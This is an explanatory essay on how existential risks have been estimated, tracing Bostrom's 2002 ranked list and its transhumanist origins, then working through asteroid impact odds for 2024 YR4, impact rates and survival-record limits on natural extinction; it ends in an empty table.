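# Existential risk estimates in the transhumanist tradition: asteroids, pathogens and advanced AI

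## Transhumanism and the first ranked lists of existential risks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a transhumanist journal. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Several of the researchers who first estimated the probability of human extinction came from that movement or worked alongside it. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, dates existential risk studies as a unified subject from Bostrom's paper.

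Bostrom listed eleven ways intelligent life from Earth could die out in a sudden disaster, and tried to rank them roughly from most to least probable. Here is his order, with his main reasons for each.

| Rank | Scenario | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Engineering studies of self-replicating machines that nobody has built; attack looks easier than defence |
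| 2 | Nuclear war | Existing arsenals; nobody can be sure that humanity would survive the aftermath |
| 3 | Humanity lives in a simulation and someone shuts it down | A philosophical argument about future computing power |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | A thought experiment about a machine with the wrong goal |
| 5 | Genetically engineered pathogen | Advances in genetics; an experiment that accidentally produced a lethal mousepox virus |
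| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology | Precautions exist, but military pressure could defeat them |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | A catch-all |
| 8 | Physics disasters | Speculation about particle accelerators, with cosmic rays as partial reassurance |
| 9 | Natural disease | More travel, food trade and city life |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | A collision with a body of 1 km or more about every 500,000 years; past mass extinctions |
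| 11 | Runaway global warming | A comparison with Venus |

Only the tenth entry, asteroid impact, rests on a rate of past events, and Bostrom ranked it seven places below the shutdown of a simulation that nobody has ever detected. He ordered the dangers by how likely he thought them, so a hazard could rank low precisely because astronomers had measured it and found it small. He also warned that he meant the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim. He gave reasons for taking both simulation shutdown and an engineered virus seriously, but said very little about why the first ranks higher. He left out supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts because he thought them too unlikely to wipe out humanity.

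### The movement behind the list

Bostrom himself recounted the movement's history in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Bostrom considered the institute's mailing list, where many people first encountered transhumanist ideas in the mid-1990s, more important than its conferences. Regulars on the list included Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, and Robin Hanson, whose work on the absence of signs of alien civilizations Bostrom later used in his own estimates.

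The extropians, as this group called themselves, also had a political creed. In a list message headed *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, Bostrom explained that extropianism added something like anarcho-capitalism to transhumanism, so every extropian was a transhumanist but not every transhumanist was an extropian. In early 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to open the movement to people across the political spectrum and make it academically respectable. Bostrom (1998), in *Announcement*, told the extropians list that the association aimed to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline". In its mission statement, the association already promised to raise awareness of both the risks and the benefits of the new technologies.

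Beard and Torres argue that technology enthusiasts compiled lists of possible technological catastrophes because the technologies they hoped for were also the ones that could cause them. A gene-editing tool that might reverse ageing might also help someone build a pathogen. Molecular nanotechnology, which would in theory assemble almost anything atom by atom, could be used to clear tumours or make weapons. Anyone who expected and wanted these inventions had a reason to ask how they could go wrong.

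Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. (Beard and Torres put the founding in 2005, but the institute's own history also gives 2000.) This was a few months after the first message on SL4, a mailing list about transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks. The founders wanted to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page. MIRI now holds that human extinction is the default outcome of building AI smarter than humans, and that all AI development should stop until researchers know how to make such systems safe.

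Bostrom's 2002 paper came out of this small community. He had presented an earlier version in April 2001 in Palo Alto, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. He thanked Hanson and Brian Atkins for comments, and referred readers to Yudkowsky in the entry on superintelligence. This background helps explain why nanotechnology appears twice on the list, once at the very top, though these connections do not make the ranking wrong.

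In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, using part of a large gift to the university from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. Sandberg was among his first hires. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the institute at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, while its work on catastrophes grew alongside. In the early 2010s, as AI research revived, the staff largely wound down the enhancement work and spent more time on the risks of AI. The Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and it closed on 16 April 2024.

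Beard and Torres call the field's transhumanist beginnings its "first wave". In their account, a second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. It had no prior commitment to transhumanism, though most first-wave researchers joined it. A third wave brought in people from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, who pay less attention to single triggers and more to how fragile societies are. Beard and Torres warn that the waves are not cohesive social groups and did not replace one another; many scholars moved between them without greatly changing their views. They also place themselves in the third wave, which may bear on their judgment that transhumanist commitments narrowed the first.

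The label "transhumanist" describes where the early lists came from, and many people who use such risk estimates today would not accept it. Some transhumanists did not see existential risk as a transhumanist concern. The sociologist Steve Fuller, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, found Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because Bostrom treated risk as a threat to prevent, while Fuller wanted people to treat it as an opportunity.

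### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom began by classifying dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and he defined them as those where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

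The second half of that definition greatly widens it to include disasters other than sudden extinction. Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four kinds, and the list of eleven covers only the sudden extinctions, which he called bangs. In a crunch, people live on but never develop into "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater abilities and far longer lives. In a shriek, some posthuman society does arise but realises only a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses the things that people value.

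One of the crunches is "technological arrest", in which the transition to a posthuman world proves too hard. Nobody need die early, and life might go on much as it does now for as long as the planet allows. Bostrom still counts this as an existential disaster, because he includes what human beings could make of themselves in humanity's potential. He compares terminal harm to a group with terminal harm to a person, which for him covers a life sentence or severe brain damage as well as death. On this view, giving up advanced technology can never be the safe choice. Bostrom wrote that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risks would be nil, because failing to develop it is itself one of the disasters.

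People who see no great value in a posthuman future will not accept that accounting, and Bostrom partly concedes that it depends on values. He leaves open what "desirable" should mean, but remarks that if it means desirable for people now alive, even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost all of them would have died before it came.

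Extinction risk is the narrower risk that no humans survive. An existential disaster such as technological arrest can leave everyone alive, and humans can also die out without an existential disaster. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* explained that "humanity" did not mean the species *Homo sapiens*, and that it would not necessarily be a catastrophe if people evolved into something else, or merged with or gave way to intelligent machines. It might be one if the new forms of life had much worse lives than ours.

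The distinction also causes a problem within the ranked list. Bostrom says he is ranking threats to Earth-originating intelligent life, yet his example of badly programmed superintelligence is a machine that turns the solar system into a giant calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. The machine kills humanity, but it is itself intelligent and comes from Earth, so on a literal reading intelligent life of a sort survives. Bostrom in fact lists a flawed superintelligence a second time, among the shrieks.

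Later researchers changed the wording. On its own pages, the institute referred to the destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development", and still counted the permanent failure to develop advanced technology as a catastrophe. Beard and Torres report that in 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Many third-wave researchers prefer to refer simply to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Two estimates of "existential risk" may therefore cover different events, so comparing them requires checking which events each one covers.

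### Probability as a degree of belief

Bostrom calls the first test of an atomic bomb the first man-made existential risk. Before the test, there was some concern that the explosion would set off a runaway reaction and ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but Bostrom counts it as a risk because nobody in 1945 could yet give it a probability of zero. By probability he means the best current subjective estimate, which is how strongly one should believe something given what one knows. He uses this sense because people have to make decisions before they learn the objective facts, with only subjective estimates to go on.

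This usage has some odd results. A risk can disappear because physicists do a calculation, even though nothing has changed except what they know, and a risk can exist only because people don't know enough to rule it out. Bostrom openly accepts the second result in his entry on nuclear war, where he says that being unsure whether humanity would survive is enough to make something an existential risk. He mentions that such probabilities could be inferred from betting odds, but adds that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since nobody could collect the winnings.

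The main alternative is a frequency estimate, a probability based on how often similar events have happened. Suppose a woman opens a café and wants to know the chance that it will close within three years. If 30 of the last 100 new cafés in her town closed that soon, the frequency estimate is 30%. Those 100 cafés are her reference class, the past cases she treats as similar enough to her own. She has experience in the trade, so she could instead have picked cafés whose owners did too, of which perhaps only 10% closed. The figure she chooses becomes her prior, the probability she holds before considering a given piece of evidence.

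Then the evidence comes in: her café stands half empty on its first Saturdays. Suppose this happens to 60% of the cafés that later close and to 20% of those that last. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, compares the failing cafés that had empty Saturdays with all cafés that had them:

- from a prior of 30%: (0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 56%
- from a prior of 10%: (0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25%

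She has seen the same empty tables in both cases, but her answers differ by more than a factor of two because she started from different reference classes. Bayes's rule could not determine which class was right.

Bostrom points out that smaller asteroid impacts help researchers quantify the risk of a species-destroying one, but that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent at all. Researchers cannot, for example, count the civilisations that have built a superintelligence and see what became of them, so they have to rely on looser comparisons, theory or judgement. Bayesian reasoning permits this. Beard and Torres explain that a person can always assign some probability to any outcome, however little they know, but should never assign exactly zero, because no later evidence could then change their mind.

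That rule guarantees a number, but not a good one. Bostrom repeats two Cold War examples. President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of a nuclear war between the superpowers at between one in three and even. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and an architect of early American nuclear strategy, reportedly called it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and everyone would die in it. Both men were about as well informed as anyone alive. No such war has happened, which is strong evidence against von Neumann's certainty but weak evidence against Kennedy's estimate, because an event with a probability of one in three fails to happen two times out of three.

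### From separate dangers to a total

Bostrom described two ways of reaching an overall figure. The direct method is to go through the ways of failing one by one, give each a probability, and subtract the sum from one:

chance of success = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The formula holds if each p is the probability that a particular disaster is the one that ends humanity's prospects. If each p is instead the probability that the disaster would happen if it were the only threat, adding them counts some futures more than once. Ten independent dangers of 10% each would add up to a 100% chance of disaster, but the chance of escaping all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

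Bostrom's dangers are not independent of one another. He argues that a well-made superintelligence would help people build defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The order in which the two arrive therefore affects the probability of disaster from each, and he lists it among the things an estimator would need to know. An estimator would also need to know how much harder it is to build a worldwide defence against destructive nanomachines than to build the machines. Nobody could answer either question in 2002. Each of his four kinds of disaster also has a catch-all entry for something unforeseen, and anyone using the direct method must assign it a probability without any mechanism to reason from.

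Bostrom never carried out the sum. He meant the order of entries within each of his four kinds to show roughly which were more probable, and he made a few remarks on how the kinds compare, such as that crunches seem much less probable than bangs, but he gave no figure for any single entry. (Ord later printed figures danger by danger, in *The Precipice*, of 2020.)

What Bostrom calls the indirect method starts from general features of the world that limit the answer whatever the details of future technology. He goes through four candidates:

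- Nobody has seen signs of extraterrestrial civilisations. Somewhere between lifeless planets and civilisations that spread through space there must be at least one very improbable step, which Hanson named the Great Filter. If humanity has not yet passed it, the outlook is bad.
- People can only observe a world in which they exist, so a long record of survival may be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can make the observation.
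- The simulation argument, Bostrom's own, narrows the range of hopeful futures that a person can consistently believe in.
- Psychologists have found biases in how people judge risks. Bostrom adds a suspicion that films and novels make dramatic endings seem more likely than dull ones.

He draws modest conclusions from them. He thinks we can learn little about our prospects from the Great Filter, because current biology allows that it lies in the distant past. He rejects the application of the doomsday argument, the best-known attempt to predict humanity's future from observation selection effects, and says that the field needs more foundational work. He finds the evidence on bias ambiguous. Of the four, only the simulation argument leads him to a firmly pessimistic conclusion, and even there he doesn't estimate the chance of disaster.

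Bostrom combines these constraints with the direct considerations and writes that, in his "subjective opinion", it would be misguided to set the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. He says he lacks the room to give details, and he shows no calculation. He sets no time limit, so the figure could cover this century or the whole future. It also covers existential disaster in his broad sense, which includes technological arrest, so it is not an estimate of extinction risk. It is best treated as the considered opinion of one well-read person. His case does not depend on the figure, since he holds that even a probability of about 1% would deserve very serious attention given what is at stake.

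Other totals from the same period are hard to compare with Bostrom's estimate of existential risk, because he did not say what timespan it covered and not all of them measure the same outcome. In 2003 the cosmologist Martin Rees, who did not come from the transhumanist movement, put the chance that civilisation survives the next hundred years at perhaps 50%. Beard and Torres think that number has little scientific value but grant that it drew attention to the subject. The Future of Humanity Institute later described estimates of a 10–20% existential risk this century as fairly typical among those who had studied the question, but added that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement and that nobody can rigorously quantify the total.

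The institute's researchers were more hopeful about assessing some single hazards. They thought scientists could assess the asteroid risk from craters, telescope observations and a model of the damage that an impact of a given size would do. For future technologies, they could propose only theoretical work on what physics allows, what safeguards are feasible and who would be using the technology against whom. They wrote that there is no rigorously scientific way to predict how people will use powers they do not yet have, but they thought it would be a mistake to consider only the smaller risks that are easy to quantify.

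## Asteroid odds from orbits and impact records

Astronomers use an asteroid's orbit to calculate the chance that it will hit Earth, and they count asteroids and past impacts to estimate the chance that any asteroid of a given size will hit within a century. Headlines about a newly found asteroid give the odds for that object alone, but lists of existential risks should use the figure for a century. The chance that an impact causes human extinction is different from both, because it also depends on what the impact would do to the climate and the food supply.

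### The odds for one asteroid

On 27 December 2024, a survey telescope in Chile detected an asteroid about 60 metres across, named 2024 YR4. It had passed Earth two days earlier, at a little over twice the distance of the Moon (Farnocchia 2025, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*). It orbits the Sun about every four years, so it would come near Earth again in 2028 and 2032, and astronomers could not at first rule out a collision on 22 December 2032. An asteroid this small could severely damage one region but not threaten humanity as a whole.

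Several groups calculated the odds. One of them, the Asteroid Institute, publishes its software so that others can repeat the work, and Kennedy (2025), in *Asteroid Institute Analyzes 2024 YR4 Impact Risk*, explains the method:

1. Measure the asteroid's position against the stars on as many nights as possible.
2. Fit an orbit to the measurements. Each measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit.
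3. Draw thousands of orbits from the range that fits, and calculate each one forward to 2032, allowing for the gravity of the Sun, the Moon, the planets and the largest asteroids.
4. Count the orbits that hit Earth.

In one run, 150 of 10,000 possible orbits hit Earth, which gives odds of 1.5%. By mid-February 2025, astronomers knew the asteroid's speed to within about 0.3 metres per second. Over nearly eight years, even that small error spread its possible positions over 340,000 km, about 27 times the width of Earth. Most of the possible orbits followed almost the same path, with the asteroid arriving earlier on some and later on others.

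The odds of an impact often rise before they fall as observations narrow the range of an asteroid's possible positions. Suppose these positions are equally likely and form a line 1,000,000 km long, of which Earth covers 12,756 km. The chance of a hit is about 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%, although the asteroid has not changed course. If further observations leave a line of 200,000 km that no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to zero. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) calls this a well understood pattern.

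A rise in an asteroid's impact odds does not mean they will probably keep rising. When new observations halve the line of positions the asteroid could occupy, Earth has an even chance of staying on it, so the odds either double or fall to zero. The average of those two outcomes is the old figure. Of asteroids with accurate odds of 1%, 99 in 100 will miss, and in many of those cases the odds will rise for a while first.

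The odds for 2024 YR4 followed this pattern. The table below combines figures from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) with the later history from *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) and *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026).

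| Date | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 | Chance of hitting the Moon in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | 1.3% | |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | 1% |
| Late February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| After May 2025 | Excluded (8 March) | About 4% |
| After February 2026 | Excluded | Excluded |

NASA had never recorded a higher impact probability for an object of that size or larger. ESA's estimate peaked at 2.8% on the same day, just above the 2.7% that the much larger asteroid Apophis briefly reached in 2004.

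The Moon odds rose as the Earth odds fell because the shrinking line moved off Earth but still crossed the Moon. Anyone can roughly check the 4% by hand. De Wit and colleagues give the asteroid's expected position in 2032 along one axis, measured in kilometres from Earth. Before the last observations it was −269,000, with a standard error of 23,000. To hit the Moon, the asteroid had to pass between −260,500 and −257,870, a gap 2,630 km wide. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the chance is the width of that gap times the height of the curve there:

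2,630 × (0.364 ÷ 23,000) ≈ 4.2%

In February 2026 de Wit and colleagues used the James Webb Space Telescope to find the asteroid 2024 YR4 again, when it was too faint for any telescope on the ground. Their new position for it was −280,610, with a standard error of 720, which puts the Moon about 28 standard errors away. They expect the asteroid to pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km, and they rule out any collision with Earth for the next hundred years.

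The asteroid was on the same course all along. The astronomer Richard Binzel said in Smithsonian Magazine's *The riskiest asteroid ever is no longer a threat* that the true probability is either zero or one, and anything between is "just the space of your uncertainty". The 3% was therefore a subjective probability in Bostrom's sense, even though it came from telescope observations and the laws of motion. Most people with the same measurements would have reached nearly the same number, which is rarely true of subjective probabilities.

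Impact odds can also stay high because astronomers can no longer observe the asteroid. De Wit and colleagues considered a hypothetical 10-metre asteroid on the same orbit. Ground telescopes would have lost it in early February 2025, while its chance of hitting Earth was still above 1%, and without Webb the estimate would have stayed there. On 16 November 2026, ESA's risk list, which includes every known object with a non-zero chance of impact, contained 2,215 asteroids (ESA 2026).

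### How often asteroids hit

Farnocchia related the impact odds for 2024 YR4 to the general rate of impacts. An asteroid of that size hits Earth about once in 5,000 years. If one in a hundred asteroids that reach a 1% chance of impact goes on to hit, one of that size should reach 1% about every 50 years. The alarm over 2024 YR4 was unusual, but a good survey should occasionally find a similar case.

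Astronomers estimate the impact rate from several records because no single one covers every size. Small bodies burn up or explode in the atmosphere often enough for cameras and other sensors to count them. Larger ones arrive too rarely for that, but telescopes can find them in space. Craters preserve evidence of some of the biggest impacts of the distant past, although erosion and the oceans have hidden many others. Together, the records show that larger impacts are much rarer.

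| Diameter | Average time between impacts |
|---|---|
| About 10 m | 10 years |
| About 60 m | 5,000 years |
| 140 m or more | 11,000 to 25,000 years |
| 1 km or more | 100,000 to 1,000,000 years |

De Wit and colleagues cite the rate for 10-metre objects, and *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) gives the range for the largest objects. The 140-metre row covers the three newest estimates that Nugent, Andersen and colleagues collected in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025), including their own.

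Impact records and telescope surveys leave a gap between them. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) points out that bodies between 10 cm and 10 metres are too rare for most camera networks and too faint for most telescope surveys. *Debiased orbit and absolute-magnitude distributions for near-Earth objects* (2018) also had to assume a typical density, speed and reflectivity for the incoming rocks to compare its predictions with recorded fireballs.

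Nugent and colleagues used a simple method for the larger asteroids. They generated five million imaginary ones, with orbits distributed like those of the real population, and followed them all for 150 years. Three hit Earth. That gives each asteroid a chance of about 4 in a billion per year:

3 ÷ (5,000,000 × 150) = 4 × 10⁻⁹

They then multiplied by an estimated 22,800 real asteroids of 140 metres or more and got one impact about every 11,000 years. Six undergraduates did the calculation as a semester project, and the authors acknowledge that three hits is a small number. They repeated the calculation with two and four hits to gauge the error, but the real uncertainty is wider, since a count of three is compatible with a true average anywhere from below one to nearly nine.

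Other researchers have reached similar answers by different methods. Nugent and colleagues list eight estimates for asteroids of about this size, made between 1941 and 2025, and all but one are within a factor of ten of each other. They infer that undiscovered asteroids probably move on the same sorts of orbits as known ones. If surveys had been missing a large and dangerous group, the estimates should have shifted as discoveries accumulated. They make an exception for objects from other solar systems, of which astronomers had then found only two.

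### Counting asteroids that nobody has seen

To estimate how many asteroids exist, researchers first work out what fraction a survey would detect. For example, a computer might place 1,000 simulated asteroids of one kind around the Sun and check which ones a real telescope would have detected, given where it pointed each night and how faint an object it could see. If it would have detected 250, the survey finds about a quarter of that kind, so 100 real discoveries would imply a population of about 400.

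Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, did this for many combinations of orbit and brightness, using more than 15,000 near-Earth objects that the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona detected between 2013 and 2022. Because a small pale asteroid can reflect as much sunlight as a large dark one, they converted brightness to size using the typical mix of pale and dark surfaces among 428 objects that NASA's WISE telescope observed in infrared. They estimate that there are 830 ± 60 near-Earth objects wider than 1 km and 20,000 ± 2,000 wider than 140 metres.

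These figures are good but not exact. An earlier study that Nesvorný and colleagues cite estimated 981 ± 19 of the larger objects, a range that does not overlap with theirs. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* (2025) lists 873 known asteroids wider than 1 km, more than the model's central estimate for the whole population. The model's margin of error just about covers the difference, and many of the listed sizes are rough estimates based on brightness.

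The model also provides a check on Bostrom's rate of one collision with a body of 1 km or more every 500,000 years. Nugent and colleagues put each asteroid's yearly chance of impact at 4 in a billion, and an older study they cite put it at about 1.7 in a billion. If large asteroids are as likely to hit as smaller ones, multiplying each figure by 830 asteroids gives one impact every 300,000 to 700,000 years, with Bostrom's figure in the middle of that range.

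### From a rate to the risk this century

If impacts come at random and at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one in a given period is

1 − e^(−t/T)

where t is the length of the period and T is the average time between impacts. For a 1 km body, with t at 100 years and T at 500,000 years, the answer is about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. For such rare events it is almost the same as dividing t by T. For common events it is not: a 10-metre asteroid hits about once in ten years, so dividing would give a meaningless 1,000%, while the formula correctly gives a near certainty. The formula also assumes that no impact is ever "due". A long quiet spell does not make the next century more dangerous.

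The figure of 0.02% would be right for someone who had never looked at the sky. In 1998, when the US Congress ordered NASA to search for asteroids wider than 1 km, astronomers knew of about 200, or some 20% of the total, according to Astronomy (2025). By December 2025, NASA had 873 on its list and estimated that about 50 were left to find, so the search was roughly 95% complete. None of the known ones has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth in the coming century. Only the missing 5% still count:

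0.02% × 0.05 = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000

The search has thus cut the estimated risk by a factor of twenty. The lower estimate holds only as far ahead as astronomers can forecast the orbits, usually about a century. It also assumes that undiscovered asteroids are as likely to hit Earth as the rest, which may not be quite true, because surveys have the most trouble finding asteroids whose orbits keep them near the Sun in the sky.

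Surveys have reduced the risk from smaller asteroids much less. In December 2025, NASA counted 11,343 known asteroids of 140 metres or more and estimated that 14,000 remained to be found, which makes the search about 45% complete. If the total is 20,000, as Nesvorný and colleagues estimate, the search is 57% complete. On either estimate, a surprise impact that could destroy a city or a region is still far more likely than one by a 1 km asteroid.

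Comets complicate these estimates. ESA's list of November 2026 has 125 near-Earth comets and 43,112 near-Earth asteroids, and the population models include comets as a source of near-Earth objects. But some comets come from the Oort Cloud, a distant shell of icy bodies, and may take thousands of years or more to return. Surveys cannot rule out impacts by these comets in advance, because most are too far away to see until they are already falling towards the Sun.

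Estimates of how often these comets hit are much less certain. *On the coincidence between the close passage of HD7977 and the Pliocene-Pleistocene* (2025) calculates similar impact rates for 1 km bodies from the Oort Cloud and from the asteroid belt, but it studies a star that may have disturbed the cloud millions of years ago, so its result may not describe the present. Even if comets of that size hit only a tenth as often as asteroids do, they would add a 0.002% chance of an impact per century, twice the chance that remains from undiscovered asteroids.

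### Why these odds are believable

Astronomers can check some of their forecasts within hours. ESA's *Newsletter June 2026* (2026) lists seven confirmed impacts since 2022 by small asteroids that ESA's alert system, Meerkat, processed. Meerkat warned of six of them between one and ten hours before impact, but received the observations of the seventh only after it had struck. The newsletter also describes 2026 JN4, an object from May 2026 that Meerkat gave a more than 99% chance of hitting somewhere between the Indian and Pacific Oceans. Nobody has found solid evidence that it entered the atmosphere, so ESA has left it off its list of impacts.

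The forecasts for 2024 YR4 also held up. On 4 February 2025, when the odds of impact were still above 1%, Farnocchia presented simulations of how they might change with new observations. He expected them to fall below 0.1%, but said they could exceed 20% in the worst case. They fell below 0.1% within the month. A year later, observations by the Webb telescope placed the asteroid half a standard error from the position predicted by the earlier orbit. This tested the physics directly, since an error in the orbit would have made the predicted position wrong.

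NASA, ESA and the Italian service NEODyS each calculated the odds from the same observations with their own software. Their agreement was partly coordinated. In January 2025, as the odds approached 1%, the three centres met to compare how they weighted measurements and which ones they threw out, and they agreed that they should all cross 1% at the same time. Vavilov, Liu and Hestroffer (2025) stress in *Reweighting the Observations* that the fitted orbit depends strongly on the weighting. The odds therefore involve some judgment, but new observations soon limit how much difference it can make, and by late February no choice of weights could have justified odds of 3%.

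To test a 3% impact probability directly, astronomers would need to count the hits among many asteroids given that figure. A single miss does not prove it correct, just as peace did not prove Kennedy's odds of nuclear war wrong. But astronomers can test everything that goes into the number, from the accuracy of the measurements to the law of gravity. Critics of listing AI alongside asteroids argue that AI risk estimates have no comparable support.

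The confirmed forecasts provide less evidence about large impacts, because Meerkat's successes all involved small objects. Even for these, the yearly count is erratic. ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) reports four objects found before impact in 2024 and none in 2025, which it attributes to small numbers rather than to a change in the true rate. Nobody has observed a 1 km asteroid hitting Earth, so the rate of such impacts is calculated from the number of these asteroids and from orbital mechanics, both of which are well established.

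### Would everyone die?

The chance of extinction from an impact is the chance of the impact multiplied by the chance that it would kill everyone. Astronomers know the chance of an impact fairly well but can hardly measure the chance that it would kill everyone. The 0.001% above is the chance of a collision, and it would equal the chance of extinction only if a 1 km asteroid were certain to leave no survivors.

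The harm an asteroid can do depends heavily on its size. Nugent and colleagues describe a study of asteroids under 300 metres, which its authors considered too small to have global effects. These can kill through blast and heat, and perhaps by causing tsunamis. Some asteroids of up to 200 metres would harm nobody if they fell in a remote place, but one of 180 to 200 metres has a small chance of affecting a million people if it falls in a crowded place. NASA's search uses 1 km as the threshold for a global catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is far short of extinction, since it could kill a large part of humanity and still leave many millions alive.

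Most deaths from a very large impact would probably happen far from the crater. Dust and smoke could block sunlight and cool the planet, and sulphur from the rocks could add to the cooling and cause acid rain. In the worst case, plants would stop photosynthesising. To estimate how many people would survive, researchers have to work out how much dust would reach the upper atmosphere, how long it would stay there, how much the climate would cool and how far harvests would fall. They also need to know how much food people would have stored, whether they would share it, and whether anyone could grow or catch enough to live on. Each answer depends on the one before, and the last ones depend on how people would behave in conditions nobody has experienced.

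Nugent and colleagues note that models of the global effects of very large impacts are hard to validate because there is so little data, and that all the studies of such impacts stress how uncertain their results are. An object about 10 km wide probably caused the extinction of the dinosaurs some 65 million years ago, but that extinction is only indirect evidence of how humans, with farms, grain stores and fishing boats, would cope. For smaller global disasters, researchers borrow evidence from volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests.

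This uncertainty is much larger than the uncertainty about orbits. If one in ten collisions with a 1 km asteroid would wipe out humanity, the remaining asteroid risk would be 1 in a million per century. If the true share were one in a thousand, the risk would be 1 in 100 million. Both shares are illustrative, and we can't learn from telescope observations which is closer to the truth. A 10 km asteroid is much more likely to kill everyone but much less likely to hit Earth, so a careful estimate has to add up the risk across sizes rather than use an average impact. The long survival of our species provides a separate upper limit on the total risk from nature, which does not depend on climate models.

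### What people could do about it

When NASA and ESA publish the odds of an impact, they assume that nobody will deflect the asteroid. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a moonlet about 150 metres wide that circles a larger asteroid. The collision changed the moonlet's speed by only 2.6 millimetres per second, but it shortened the time the moonlet takes to complete an orbit by 33 minutes. The effect of a tiny push grows over the years, as the effect of a tiny error in speed does, so ten years' warning is far more useful than one.

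*Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) calculated that a spacecraft of tens to hundreds of kilograms, launched in late 2027 or during most of 2028, could shift the asteroid's position in 2032 by 1,000 km, enough to turn a grazing hit into a miss. Earth's radius is about 6,400 km, so an asteroid heading for the middle of the planet would need a push more than six times as strong. The calculation also assumes that the asteroid has a particular mass and would respond similarly to Dimorphos, but no one had measured its mass or response.

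The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that, despite DART's success, humanity had no way to deflect an asteroid found on course for Earth. The search for asteroids has also depended on money and political will. An American law required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres by 2020, but by 2025 it had found fewer than half by its own estimate. Two new telescopes should now speed up the search. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile began its main survey in the summer of 2026, and as of early 2025 NASA planned to launch NEO Surveyor, an infrared telescope built to find asteroids, no earlier than September 2027.

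## What humanity's survival so far can show

Humans have survived every natural hazard of the last 200,000 years, including any that scientists have yet to identify. A natural hazard that was both common and deadly enough to wipe out humanity would probably have done so already. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this record to put an upper limit on the combined risk of extinction from all natural causes. Their method avoids the hardest step in the asteroid estimates, which is guessing how many people would survive the cold and the failed harvests.

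### A limit on all natural risks together

Suppose the chance of natural extinction is the same every year, and call it m. The chance of surviving for t years is then

e^(−mt)

The asteroid formula gave the chance of at least one impact in a period. This one gives the chance of getting through a period with no extinction. For a record of 200,000 years, roughly the age of some early modern human fossils from Ethiopia, it gives:

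- at a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000: e^(−14.3) ≈ 0.0000006, or less than one in a million
- at a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000: e^(−2.3) ≈ 10%
- at a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000: e^(−0.23) ≈ 79%

Humanity would almost certainly not have survived this long if the yearly risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000, and at 1 in 87,000 our ancestors would have needed some luck. Over a century, those two rates come to about 0.7% and 0.1%. A longer survival record gives a tighter limit on the risk, so the limit depends on the chosen starting point.

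| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving so long | Yearly risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
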